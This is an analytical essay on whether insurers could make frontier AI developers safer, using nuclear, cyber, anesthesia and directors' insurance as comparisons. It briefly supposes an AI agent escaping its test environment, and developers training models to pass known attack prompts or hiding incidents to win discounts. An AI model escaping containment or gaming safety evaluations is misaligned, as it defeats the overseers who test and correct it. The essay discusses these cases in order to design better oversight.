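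INPO sends experienced staff from other plants to watch operators at work, and gives each plant a confidential grade from 1, the best, to 5. Insurers have used these grades and their own inspections to set premiums. American Nuclear Insurers is the only pool that writes nuclear liability cover in the United States, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so a utility that dislikes its questions can't go elsewhere. The pool therefore doesn't face the competition that discouraged insurers from asking hard questions in directors' and officers' insurance.

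The savings from a good grade are hard to establish. Premiums reportedly differ by up to about 40% between plants, but this figure is difficult to trace to a published rating plan. It could mean the gap between the best and worst plants or the largest discount from an average price, so it is best treated as unconfirmed.

Even if the figure is right, the dollar amount is small. The average liability premium for a site was about $1.5 million in 2025, and 40% of that is $600,000. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour takes in $960,000 a day. Its owner would lose more from one day's unplanned shutdown than it could save in a year by moving from the worst liability premium to the best. The same percentage might be worth more on the plant's property insurance, but a $600,000 discount is probably not why a utility is careful.

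The property mutual, NEIL, gives its members a bigger reason to watch one another. AM Best, a firm that rates insurers, reports that NEIL can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium after a loss. A member that pays $3 million a year could therefore owe up to $30 million after a fire at another member's plant. NEIL has never used this power, but the possibility explains why members would accept visits from the mutual's nuclear engineers. NEIL also requires each member to have an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral, so that it can pay if NEIL demands the money. A mutual of frontier AI developers with the same rule would need collateral from any member rated below investment grade.

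American reactors became more reliable. Annual unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000, and no American plant has had another accident as serious as Three Mile Island. But over the same period the federal regulator tightened its rules, operators trained on better simulators, and INPO spread lessons from one plant to the next. Every plant had insurance and inspections, so there is no group of uninspected plants to compare them with.

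Reactor owners also had plenty of money at stake without any insurance discount, because a plant that avoids faults also avoids shutdowns. In 2014 the economist Catherine Hausman studied reactors that utilities had sold to companies whose income depended more directly on how much electricity they produced. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and some measures of it improved.

A frontier developer has a weaker incentive of this kind. It loses a month of sales if it tests a model for an extra month, and a model that gives a few users dangerous advice may keep earning money.

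### Cyber insurance

Some cyber insurers now also scan applicants' systems from the internet, because answers to questionnaires are unreliable. A scan can reveal a server with a known flaw or a remote-access page that anyone can reach, and the insurer can repeat it every week and warn the customer about new problems. It can't show whether the company keeps usable backups or how many employees have an administrator's password, so insurers still need the questionnaire.

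Insurers offer customers with better security discounts of up to about 25%, though a typical customer saves less. The discount makes sense for the insurer if better security predicts fewer losses. Suppose a policy costs $10,000 and the expected claims are $6,000. If companies that require a second login step have 25% lower claims, the insurer can charge them $7,500 and keep the same percentage margin.

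Companies that adopted the login step early may have been attacked less often because they also had better technicians, who patched servers faster, and not because of the step itself. A company that adds the step only to get the discount, and leaves its servers unpatched, may be attacked almost as often as before. Evidence can therefore be good enough to set a price without showing how to prevent attacks, and the same would be true of any measure of a frontier developer's governance.

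People who think cyber insurance works often cite insurers' loss ratios, which are claims divided by premiums. A low ratio is good for an insurer, but an insurer can get one in several ways. For example, suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers who each pay $10,000 a year. Hackers succeed against 60 of them, and each attack costs $100,000.

| What changes | Successful attacks on the 1,000 companies | Claims paid | Premiums | Loss ratio |
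|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | $6 million | $10 million | 60% |
| The insurer raises its prices by half | 60 | $6 million | $15 million | 40% |
| The insurer drops 200 risky customers, who suffer 28 of the attacks | 60 | $3.2 million | $8 million | 40% |
| Customers must bear the first third of each loss | 60 | $4 million | $10 million | 40% |
| Customers improve their security | 40 | $4 million | $10 million | 40% |

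The insurer's accounts improve equally in the last four rows, but hackers do less damage only in the last one.

Actual cyber loss ratios have varied widely. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners reported ratios for US insurers of roughly 35% in 2018 and about two-thirds in 2020 and 2021, when ransomware attacks surged. From 2022 to 2024 the ratio was around half or less. Even within 2020, some of the largest insurers paid out less than half of their cyber premiums, while others paid out all of them or slightly more.

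Insurers demanded better security after 2020, and many refused to cover companies without multi-factor authentication. But they also raised prices, and American cyber premiums more than doubled in the year to the end of 2021, according to Marsh's index. If claims had stayed the same, doubling premiums would have cut a loss ratio of 66% to 33%, a larger fall than the market's ratio showed. Ransom payments also dropped worldwide in 2022, perhaps partly because the war in Ukraine disrupted criminal gangs. Better security may have contributed to the lower loss ratio, but these other changes could account for it on their own.

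Differences between insurers are just as hard to interpret. An insurer that scans its customers may have a low ratio because its warnings prevent attacks, or because the scans help it turn away the companies most likely to be attacked. The insurer could test the warnings fairly by offering them to a random half of its customers and counting successful attacks in both halves.

Some scholars think insurers have done little for security, or have even made it worse. Trout summarizes the objections of Kenneth Abraham, Daniel Schwarcz and other critics of regulation by insurance, who say that insurers underprice risks to win customers, fail to coordinate with one another, and sometimes encourage policyholders to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

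Hidden information is a particular problem after a breach. In 2023 Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people in the industry and reported that lawyers who manage a breach often tell investigators not to write a full report, because plaintiffs might obtain it. Insurers often help choose those lawyers. Avoiding a full report protects the insurer from one expensive lawsuit, but other customers don't learn how the hackers got in. A frontier developer's lawyers could give the same advice after an agent escaped from a test, and the insurer would have less evidence when it next set a price.

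### Anesthesia

In anesthesia, insurers helped mainly by sharing their claims records. In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began its Closed Claims Project, in which doctors read insurers' records of closed malpractice cases and noted what had gone wrong. Together the insurers had records of hundreds of such accidents, while a single hospital might see one in several years.

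By 1990 the project had 1,541 cases. About a third involved breathing problems, and most of those had killed the patient or caused brain damage. Often the patient wasn't getting enough air, or a doctor had put the breathing tube into the esophagus instead of the windpipe. The reviewers judged that better monitoring could have prevented 72% of the breathing accidents. The pulse oximeter and the capnograph were especially promising. A pulse oximeter clips to a finger and shows how much oxygen is in the blood. A capnograph measures the carbon dioxide in each breath, and it shows almost none if the tube is in the esophagus.

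The profession adopted monitoring standards in 1986, and some insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who used the new devices. For a doctor paying $20,000 a year, a 20% cut would save $4,000, which would cover part of the price of a monitor. It was also clearer how a monitor would prevent an accident than how a single security tool does when a company installs it for a discount.

Trout and colleagues write that the project helped to sharply reduce deaths and made insurance easier to get. In a widely quoted 1999 estimate, the Institute of Medicine put deaths at one in 5,000 anesthetics in the early 1980s and about one in 200,000 to 300,000 by the late 1990s, which would be at least a fortyfold fall. But in 2002 the anesthesiologist Robert Lagasse estimated the rate at about one in 13,000, which would make the fall less than threefold. Estimates differ because researchers disagree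 about when to blame the anesthetic for the death of an already very ill patient.

Harvard's teaching hospitals introduced anesthesia monitoring standards in 1985, a year before the national ones. Among relatively healthy patients, the anesthesiologist John Eichhorn counted ten serious accidents in about 757,000 anesthetics before the change and one in about 244,000 after it. At the old rate, the hospitals would have expected about three accidents in the second period, with about a one-in-six chance of having one or none. The result is encouraging but could easily be luck.

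The project's own data raise a more serious doubt. In 2006 Frederick Cheney and colleagues found that the share of claims involving death or brain damage had fallen steadily from 1975 to 2000. The decline began before the new monitors became common, and it seemed unrelated to their spread. Better drugs, better training and safer anesthesia machines could all have contributed. Claims are also an imperfect measure. The files can show that breathing problems cause many of the lawsuits, but they don't record how many operations went well, so they can't be used to calculate how often patients die.

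The project probably made anesthesia safer, since it identified a common cause of death and a device that detects it in seconds. There is much less reason to credit the premium cuts, because the professional standards would have pushed doctors to buy monitors anyway, and no one has separated the effect of the discount from that of the standards.

### What frontier AI has in common with these cases

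In the table, "causal evidence" means evidence that insurers' actions reduced losses. Evidence that they charged different prices doesn't count.

| Case | Number of insureds | Loss data | Insurers' access to evidence | Price difference | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors and officers | Thousands of public companies | Many lawsuits | Applications and meetings with executives | About 32% in Canada; 10% to 20% for a poor board score at one US insurer | Very weak |
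| Nuclear power | 95 reactors in the liability pool | Very few large claims, many small faults | Repeated inspections and INPO grades | Reportedly up to 40%; unconfirmed | Weak to moderate for inspections; very weak for price |
| Cyber | A very large number of businesses | Many claims, but attacks change quickly | Questionnaires and outside scans | Up to about 25% | Weak and disputed |
| Anesthesia | Tens of thousands of doctors | Large pool of closed claims | Detailed files on each accident | 15% to 25% | Moderate for shared data; weak for price |
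| Frontier developers | Perhaps a dozen | Almost no insurance claims | Depends on each developer's consent | Unknown | None yet |

Frontier AI most resembles nuclear power in the number of companies and the size of the worst accident. Trout argues that insurers can do the most good with rare catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers already punish a company for ordinary defects in its products. He favors a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers the major developers and has no competitors. American nuclear insurance is much like this, so it is a reasonable model. But the nuclear industry also had a strong federal regulator. Its reactors operated for decades, so what an inspector learned about a plant's weaknesses was still relevant on the next visit, whereas a frontier developer may replace its main model within months.

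Underwriters would also face the main difficulty of directors' and officers' insurance, which is that the executives they assess choose the insurer. They would largely want to know whether those executives listen to bad news, but if there were several insurers, a developer could choose the one that asked the fewest questions.

Insuring frontier AI is more like cyber insurance in that the risks change quickly and people deliberately look for weaknesses. Insurers could imitate cyber insurers' scans by regularly testing the models that developers sell. But they couldn't scan a model that only the developer's staff can use, and they have far too few customers to learn from the results as a cyber insurer can.

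Anesthesia offers the most useful method, although it is the case least like AI. Twelve developers will not produce 1,541 large claims. If they produce six in ten years, and one kind of failure causes a third of all such claims, there is about a 35% chance that at most one of the six will involve it. Investigators could easily dismiss the pattern as an isolated accident. They would need to include near misses, such as an agent that left its test environment but did no damage, and the much larger number of failures among businesses that use the models. Developers would have to write full reports on their failures and show them to people outside the company, against their lawyers' advice.

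## Would insurance prices change what frontier developers do?

A lower premium may not be enough to persuade a developer to show outsiders its failures. Suppose a developer buys a $300 million tower of coverage at a 5% rate on line, so it pays $15 million a year. If insurers charged it 40% more for bad governance, about the largest difference anyone has reported for nuclear plants, it would pay an extra $6 million a year. That is about 0.035% of Anthropic's $16.96 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026, and it would be an even smaller share of a full year's revenue.

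A rich company may still respond to a small saving, since its finance director should be glad to spend $1 million to save $6 million. The relevant comparison is therefore between the saving and the cost of behaving more safely. In the table, the audit cost comes from Brundage and colleagues, and the other costs are assumptions based partly on Anthropic's revenue.

| What the developer would have to do | Cost | Worth doing to save $6 million? |
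|---|---|---|
| Pay for a level 2 audit | $1 million | Yes |
| Hire eight engineers to check what its agents do | $4 million | Yes |
| Delay a launch by a week and lose 1% of that week's revenue | $13 million | No |
| Delay a launch by a month and lose 5% of that month's revenue | $280 million | No |

On these assumptions, the $6 million saving would pay for better records and closer monitoring, but it wouldn't persuade a developer to hold back a model. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic warns investors that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models learn to improve themselves, and executives who believe that won't delay a model for a saving of this size.

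Insurance prices change behavior when the saving is large compared with the effort or expense of being careful. Tomei and colleagues describe owners of commercial buildings who installed new roofs to get better rates. The owners also accepted higher deductibles, which lowered their premiums without making the buildings safer. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let insurers monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and they then became 30% safer still.

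The evidence from underground fuel tanks is better, because the owners didn't choose which insurance system they were in. In a 2011 study that Trout also cites, Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White examined a state that closed its public cleanup fund and left tank owners to buy private insurance. Leaks fell by more than 20%, as owners closed or replaced the tanks most likely to leak. But the study compared private insurance with public cover whose price didn't depend on risk, rather than with no insurance. Insurers could also judge a tank by its age and construction, and they have no measures that simple for a frontier developer.

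### Refusals and conditions

An insurer that refuses to insure a developer puts more pressure on it than one that raises the price by 40%, but only if the developer needs the policy. Anthropic could pay a $300 million claim from its cash many times over, so a refusal would matter to it mainly if a customer, a lender or the law required the insurance.

Insurers can also make coverage conditional on safeguards. Trout suggests they could require protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Cyber insurers already require a second login step. A condition is useful when an insurer can recognize a good safeguard but can't calculate how much it reduces the risk.

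What the insurance is worth to the developer limits what insurers can demand. Suppose the $300 million tower is worth $20 million a year to the developer and costs $15 million. The developer gains $5 million a year by buying it, so it will accept conditions that cost up to that much. A month's delay before each launch would cost more, so the developer will go without the insurance if the insurers demand one.

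Policies that cover only a named model, like those Hunton describes, set a stronger condition because the developer would have to ask the insurer to add each new model, which gives the insurer a chance to see the test results before launch. The developer could still launch first and go uninsured for a few weeks. Insurers would also have to work quickly. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic acknowledges that new models could arrive too fast for the company itself to evaluate properly.

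Insurers may have more influence through the thousands of businesses that use AI. PYMNTS expects these businesses' cover and premiums to depend increasingly on human approval, monitoring and records of what their AI agents do. If a hospital can't get insurance without a full record of an agent's actions, it will buy from a developer that provides one. This could improve the products that developers sell, but it would have little effect on how they test unreleased models or protect them from theft.

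### What customers require

Customers can threaten a developer with a much larger loss than insurers can. If customers who bring in 5% of Anthropic's revenue refused to buy from developers without audited AI liability cover, Anthropic would risk losing about $3.4 billion a year at its third-quarter revenue rate by going without it, more than 500 times the $6 million premium difference. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic expects to depend on a limited number of large customers, so a few of them might be enough to pose this threat.

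So far the evidence concerns only ordinary insurance. Trout writes that developers practically need general liability and cyber policies to do business with large companies, but gives no figures. No major customer is publicly known to require a frontier developer to carry AI liability cover, or to ask whether the developer's insurer has seen an audit.

Customers may prefer that the developer itself promise to cover their losses, rather than rely on its insurance. Tomei and colleagues report that AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales, and Anthropic has given some uncapped indemnities. If a bank has such a promise from a company that holds more than $130 billion, it has little reason to ask about a $300 million policy. The indemnity gives the developer a reason to avoid harming the bank, but no insurer inspects the developer before the developer grants it.

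### Directors' own money

The people who run a developer may care little about its premium. According to International Business Times, Anthropic's founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose five members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. Those trustees would not benefit financially if a lower premium saved the company $6 million.

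Directors' and officers' insurance affects directors more personally. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and Delaware law generally doesn't let a company reimburse its directors for settling lawsuits that shareholders bring on the company's behalf, but insurance can cover those settlements. In 2021, Boeing's directors agreed to a $237.5 million settlement of a suit that accused them of failing to oversee the safety of the 737 Max, and their insurers paid it.

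A director with $20 million of her own money might vote to delay a model's launch if the safety team opposed it and the company's insurer threatened to exclude claims over it. An extra $6 million on the company's premium would worry her less. But the Boeing case shows that insurance can protect directors from the consequences of poor oversight, so it encourages caution only if directors believe they could lose it.

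### What lenders require

Frontier developers need to borrow so much that a small rise in their interest rate can cost them more than their insurance. An extra 0.1 percentage points of interest on $100 billion of debt is $100 million a year. Lenders who expect to lose 60% of their money when a borrower goes bankrupt should charge the extra 0.1 points if bad governance raises the annual chance of bankruptcy by about one in 600, but nobody knows whether it does.

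Lenders to Anthropic's suppliers seem to rely on protection other than insurance. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*, investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to a separate company that owns more than a gigawatt of computing systems for Anthropic, built with Google's AI chips. Anthropic's lease payments cover the debt, and the chip company Broadcom provides conditional support in a default. Raising the interest rate on this debt by 0.1 percentage points would cost the owner $34.5 million a year, which it might pass on to Anthropic through the lease.

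The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, calls similar arrangements by large technology companies "shadow borrowing," according to Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026). The companies sign long leases that resemble debt but mostly stay off their balance sheets. Lenders to the computers' owner still depend on the tenant's survival, so they have some reason to care whether a lawsuit could ruin the tenant.

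Lawyers have begun to suggest that lenders ask about AI governance. *Lenders Beware*, by the law firm Goulston & Storrs, recommends asking how a borrower trains and maintains its models. The version published in National Law Review adds that lenders may consider requiring reasonable AI governance as a condition of the loan. But no lender or supplier is publicly known to require AI liability insurance from a frontier developer.

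Lenders do insist on insurance for buildings and equipment. Techstrong IT reports that many struggle to get enough coverage for the largest AI data centers, and that some investors have backed out of deals. These withdrawals suggest that an insurance requirement can stop a project, which a $6 million surcharge almost certainly can't. Insurers that repay lenders when a borrower defaults would also have reason to examine a developer's governance, but they too are starting to reach capacity, according to Insurance Business' *AI data centres put insurers’ capacity and credit risk under stress test*.

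### The case for compulsory cover

If customers and lenders don't require the insurance, the government could. Trout's 2025 article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives a two-step test for whether such a requirement would reduce harm. The first step is to look for reasons companies take too little care without insurance. If there are none, insurance can only make them less careful. The second step is to ask whether insurers have the means and the motive to correct the problem.

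Trout gives several reasons why frontier developers might take too little care. They are racing for customers. Their founders may be overconfident, and the most optimistic company may move fastest. An accident at one developer would damage the reputation of all of them, but each would rather let the others pay to prevent it.

Safety research has a similar problem. Suppose one developer could spend $100 million on a better way to detect deceptive models. The developer would gain $40 million from fewer accidents, and five rivals who copied the method would gain $30 million each. The total benefit is $190 million, but the developer won't spend $100 million to gain $40 million. An insurer that covered all six would receive fewer claims from each, so it might pay for the research.

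On the second step, Trout argues that insurers work hardest to prevent losses when they have a lot at stake with a few customers. People in the industry told him that policies with limits above about $100 million get much more of their attention. He contrasts two ways to write a law on compulsory cover:

| | The version he rejects | The version he prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
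| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, most of them small | Named catastrophes, such as biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure |
| Limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who can provide it | Almost any insurer, including a developer's own captive | Only financially strong insurers, and no pure captives |

The bar on pure captives prevents rich developers from simply insuring themselves, an option OpenAI has already considered. If a developer's captive charges it $21 million instead of $15 million because of poor governance, the extra $6 million stays within the developer's corporate group. The captive's staff also work for the company they are supposed to restrain.

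A law barring captives would also have to require independent insurers to keep most of the risk. Otherwise, a developer could comply and still insure itself. It could use a common arrangement known as fronting, in which an outside insurer issues a policy and passes nearly all the risk to the developer's own captive. It could also buy a $2 billion policy with a $1.9 billion retention.

### Is there enough capacity for it?

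Conventional insurers probably couldn't supply $2 billion of cover to each developer. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few of them to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at an annual price of 6% to 10% of the limit. He thinks the market would fail at limits much above $500 million. If a law required insurance too early, a developer could therefore be barred from operating because no insurer sold the policy it needed. Trout wants to avoid this, and calls halting AI development for lack of insurance a "pyrrhic victory."

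His first solution is a mutual. If five developers formed one and shared a $2 billion loss equally, each would pay $400 million, about 0.3% of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June 2026. So the richest developers have enough money between them to cover such a loss, even though insurers won't.

The requirement for a financially strong insurer is harder to meet. A new mutual probably wouldn't get a high rating based on its members' promises alone. If it had to hold enough to pay two full claims at once, five members would have to contribute $800 million each. For a developer with $2 billion in cash, that is 40%. Trout suggests smaller developers could buy less cover, in proportion to how much people use their models.

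If developers won't form a mutual, Trout would have the government threaten to create a joint underwriting association, in which insurers must share a risk they don't want to take individually. Forty insurers could each contribute $50 million to provide $2 billion for one developer. If they covered five developers this way and one court ruling led to full claims against all five, each insurer would lose $250 million. Trout expects an association to cost developers more than a mutual and to prevent fewer accidents.

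Compulsory cover would widen the gap between what careful and careless developers pay, but not by enough to change their behavior much. If insurers charged 10% of a $2 billion limit, the premium would be $200 million a year. A 40% surcharge would add $80 million, which Anthropic took in about every ten hours. Insurers would influence developers mostly through their right to refuse a policy, because a developer that disliked a condition could no longer reject it and go uninsured.

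### When insurers help the wrong way

A liability insurer saves money when it prevents an accident, and also when it prevents the victims from winning in court. Suppose it has $1 million to spend, and better testing would cut its expected claims by $2 million and the expected harm to the public by $10 million. The insurer will still choose better lawyers if they would cut its expected claims by $3 million, even though they would not reduce the harm to the public. Trout cites research by Shauhin Talesh, who found that insurers covering employment disputes mostly taught employers how to avoid being sued.

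Trout proposes changing liability law so that developers must pay for certain catastrophes even if they were not negligent. Lawyers would then have less to dispute, so developers would gain more by spending on testing than on legal defense. His shorter essay cites the example of workers' compensation. American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Insurers' safety engineers may have contributed to the decline, but machinery also improved over those decades.

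Without this legal change, a single insurer for the whole industry could discourage better safeguards. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with its competitors. If one developer adopts a better safeguard, victims can argue that the others were negligent not to. An insurer that covers them all might therefore prefer that nobody adopt it. Trout acknowledges this problem, so his plan depends on new liability rules as well as compulsory insurance.

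Competition between insurers would weaken their incentive to make developers safer. If one insurer spends $2 million a year testing a developer's models, it has to recover the money through the premium. A rival that skips the tests can charge less and ask fewer questions. It can also wait until the first insurer has made the developer safer, then offer that developer a cheaper policy. Trout cites evidence that insurers with a monopoly invest more in preventing losses, including a study of Swiss housing insurance. But if a monopoly insurer insists on a useless safeguard, every developer has to adopt it.

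Developers could also learn to get good scores without becoming safer. Suppose an insurer gives a discount if fewer than 5 in 1,000 attack prompts get past a model's safeguards. A developer that has seen the prompts can train its model to refuse them, but the model may still be vulnerable to others. Using new, secret prompts for each test would help. If the insurer also gives a discount for a low number of incidents, developers may hide some, which is harder to prevent. The insurer could instead reward complete records and charge more when an auditor finds an incident that the developer left out.

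Insurance can also create moral hazard, because an insured developer has less reason to prevent losses. A $300 million policy is too small to cause much of it, for the same reason that its price has little effect. A $2 billion policy could cause more. If a developer caused a $1 billion loss and the insurer paid all of it, the developer would pay only through a higher premium later. With a $200 million retention and a 10% share of the rest, it would pay $280 million itself.

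No policy will cover the worst harms in full. Trout argues that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also reduce larger ones, and that beyond some point a higher limit wouldn't make an insurer try much harder to prevent losses. The first claim is plausible, since better control of agents could prevent both a $2 billion accident and a $50 billion one. The second is doubtful. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $50 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard would save society an average of $250 million a year, but an insurer with a $2 billion limit only $10 million. The insurer wouldn't pay for it and would have little financial reason to require it.

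### A lighter version of the plan

Trout's essay, which the Institute for Law and AI republished in January 2026, defends much the same position as his article, so it doesn't add independent support. But it has different priorities, starting with milder measures such as transparency rules, clearer liability, shared incident data and exercises in which insurers work through possible disasters. The government would then encourage developers to form a mutual, and would make cover compulsory only if that failed.

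Trout's essay replies to Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers will price AI safety in a way that makes developers reduce risk. Trout accepts that insurers may fail to distinguish a careful developer from a careless one, but argues that they could still base premiums on crude measures such as company size and the amount of use. Developers would then pay more as they expanded, which he says would slow their race.

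At the prices he expects, premiums would do very little to slow developers down. A $200 million premium is about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. If the premium rose in proportion to use, a developer that doubled its business would still pay only 0.3% of its revenue. A premium of 10% of revenue would be about $6.8 billion a year, more than three times the $2 billion limit.

The essay is also more optimistic than the article, claiming that the market could take over much of the regulation of frontier AI. The article warns that insurance depends on liability law, so it works poorly for harms spread thinly over many people or that nobody can trace to one company. A developer's insurer has no reason to prevent a harm if nobody can sue over it.

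### What would count as evidence?

The best evidence from a single company that insurance had changed its conduct would be an expensive decision that its records link to an insurer's terms. A lower premium or another certificate wouldn't show this. Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in March, but in February its insurer refuses to cover the model until the developer can withdraw it within 30 minutes. The board then delays the launch until May and records the insurer's refusal as the reason in its minutes. The evidence would be stronger if no customer or regulator had made the same demand, no recent accident had prompted it, and the developer kept the safeguard after changing insurers.

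A mutual could run a better test, even with only twelve members. It would toss a coin for each developer to decide whether to offer a discount for withdrawing faulty models faster or for keeping more complete records of incidents. After a year, an auditor who didn't know which discount each developer had been offered would score every developer's improvement on both measures. If the discounts made no difference, there would be only about a 2% chance that at least ten of the twelve improved more on the measure their discount rewarded. That result would be strong evidence that the price had changed what developers did, though the mutual would need many more years to find out whether the developers caused less harm.
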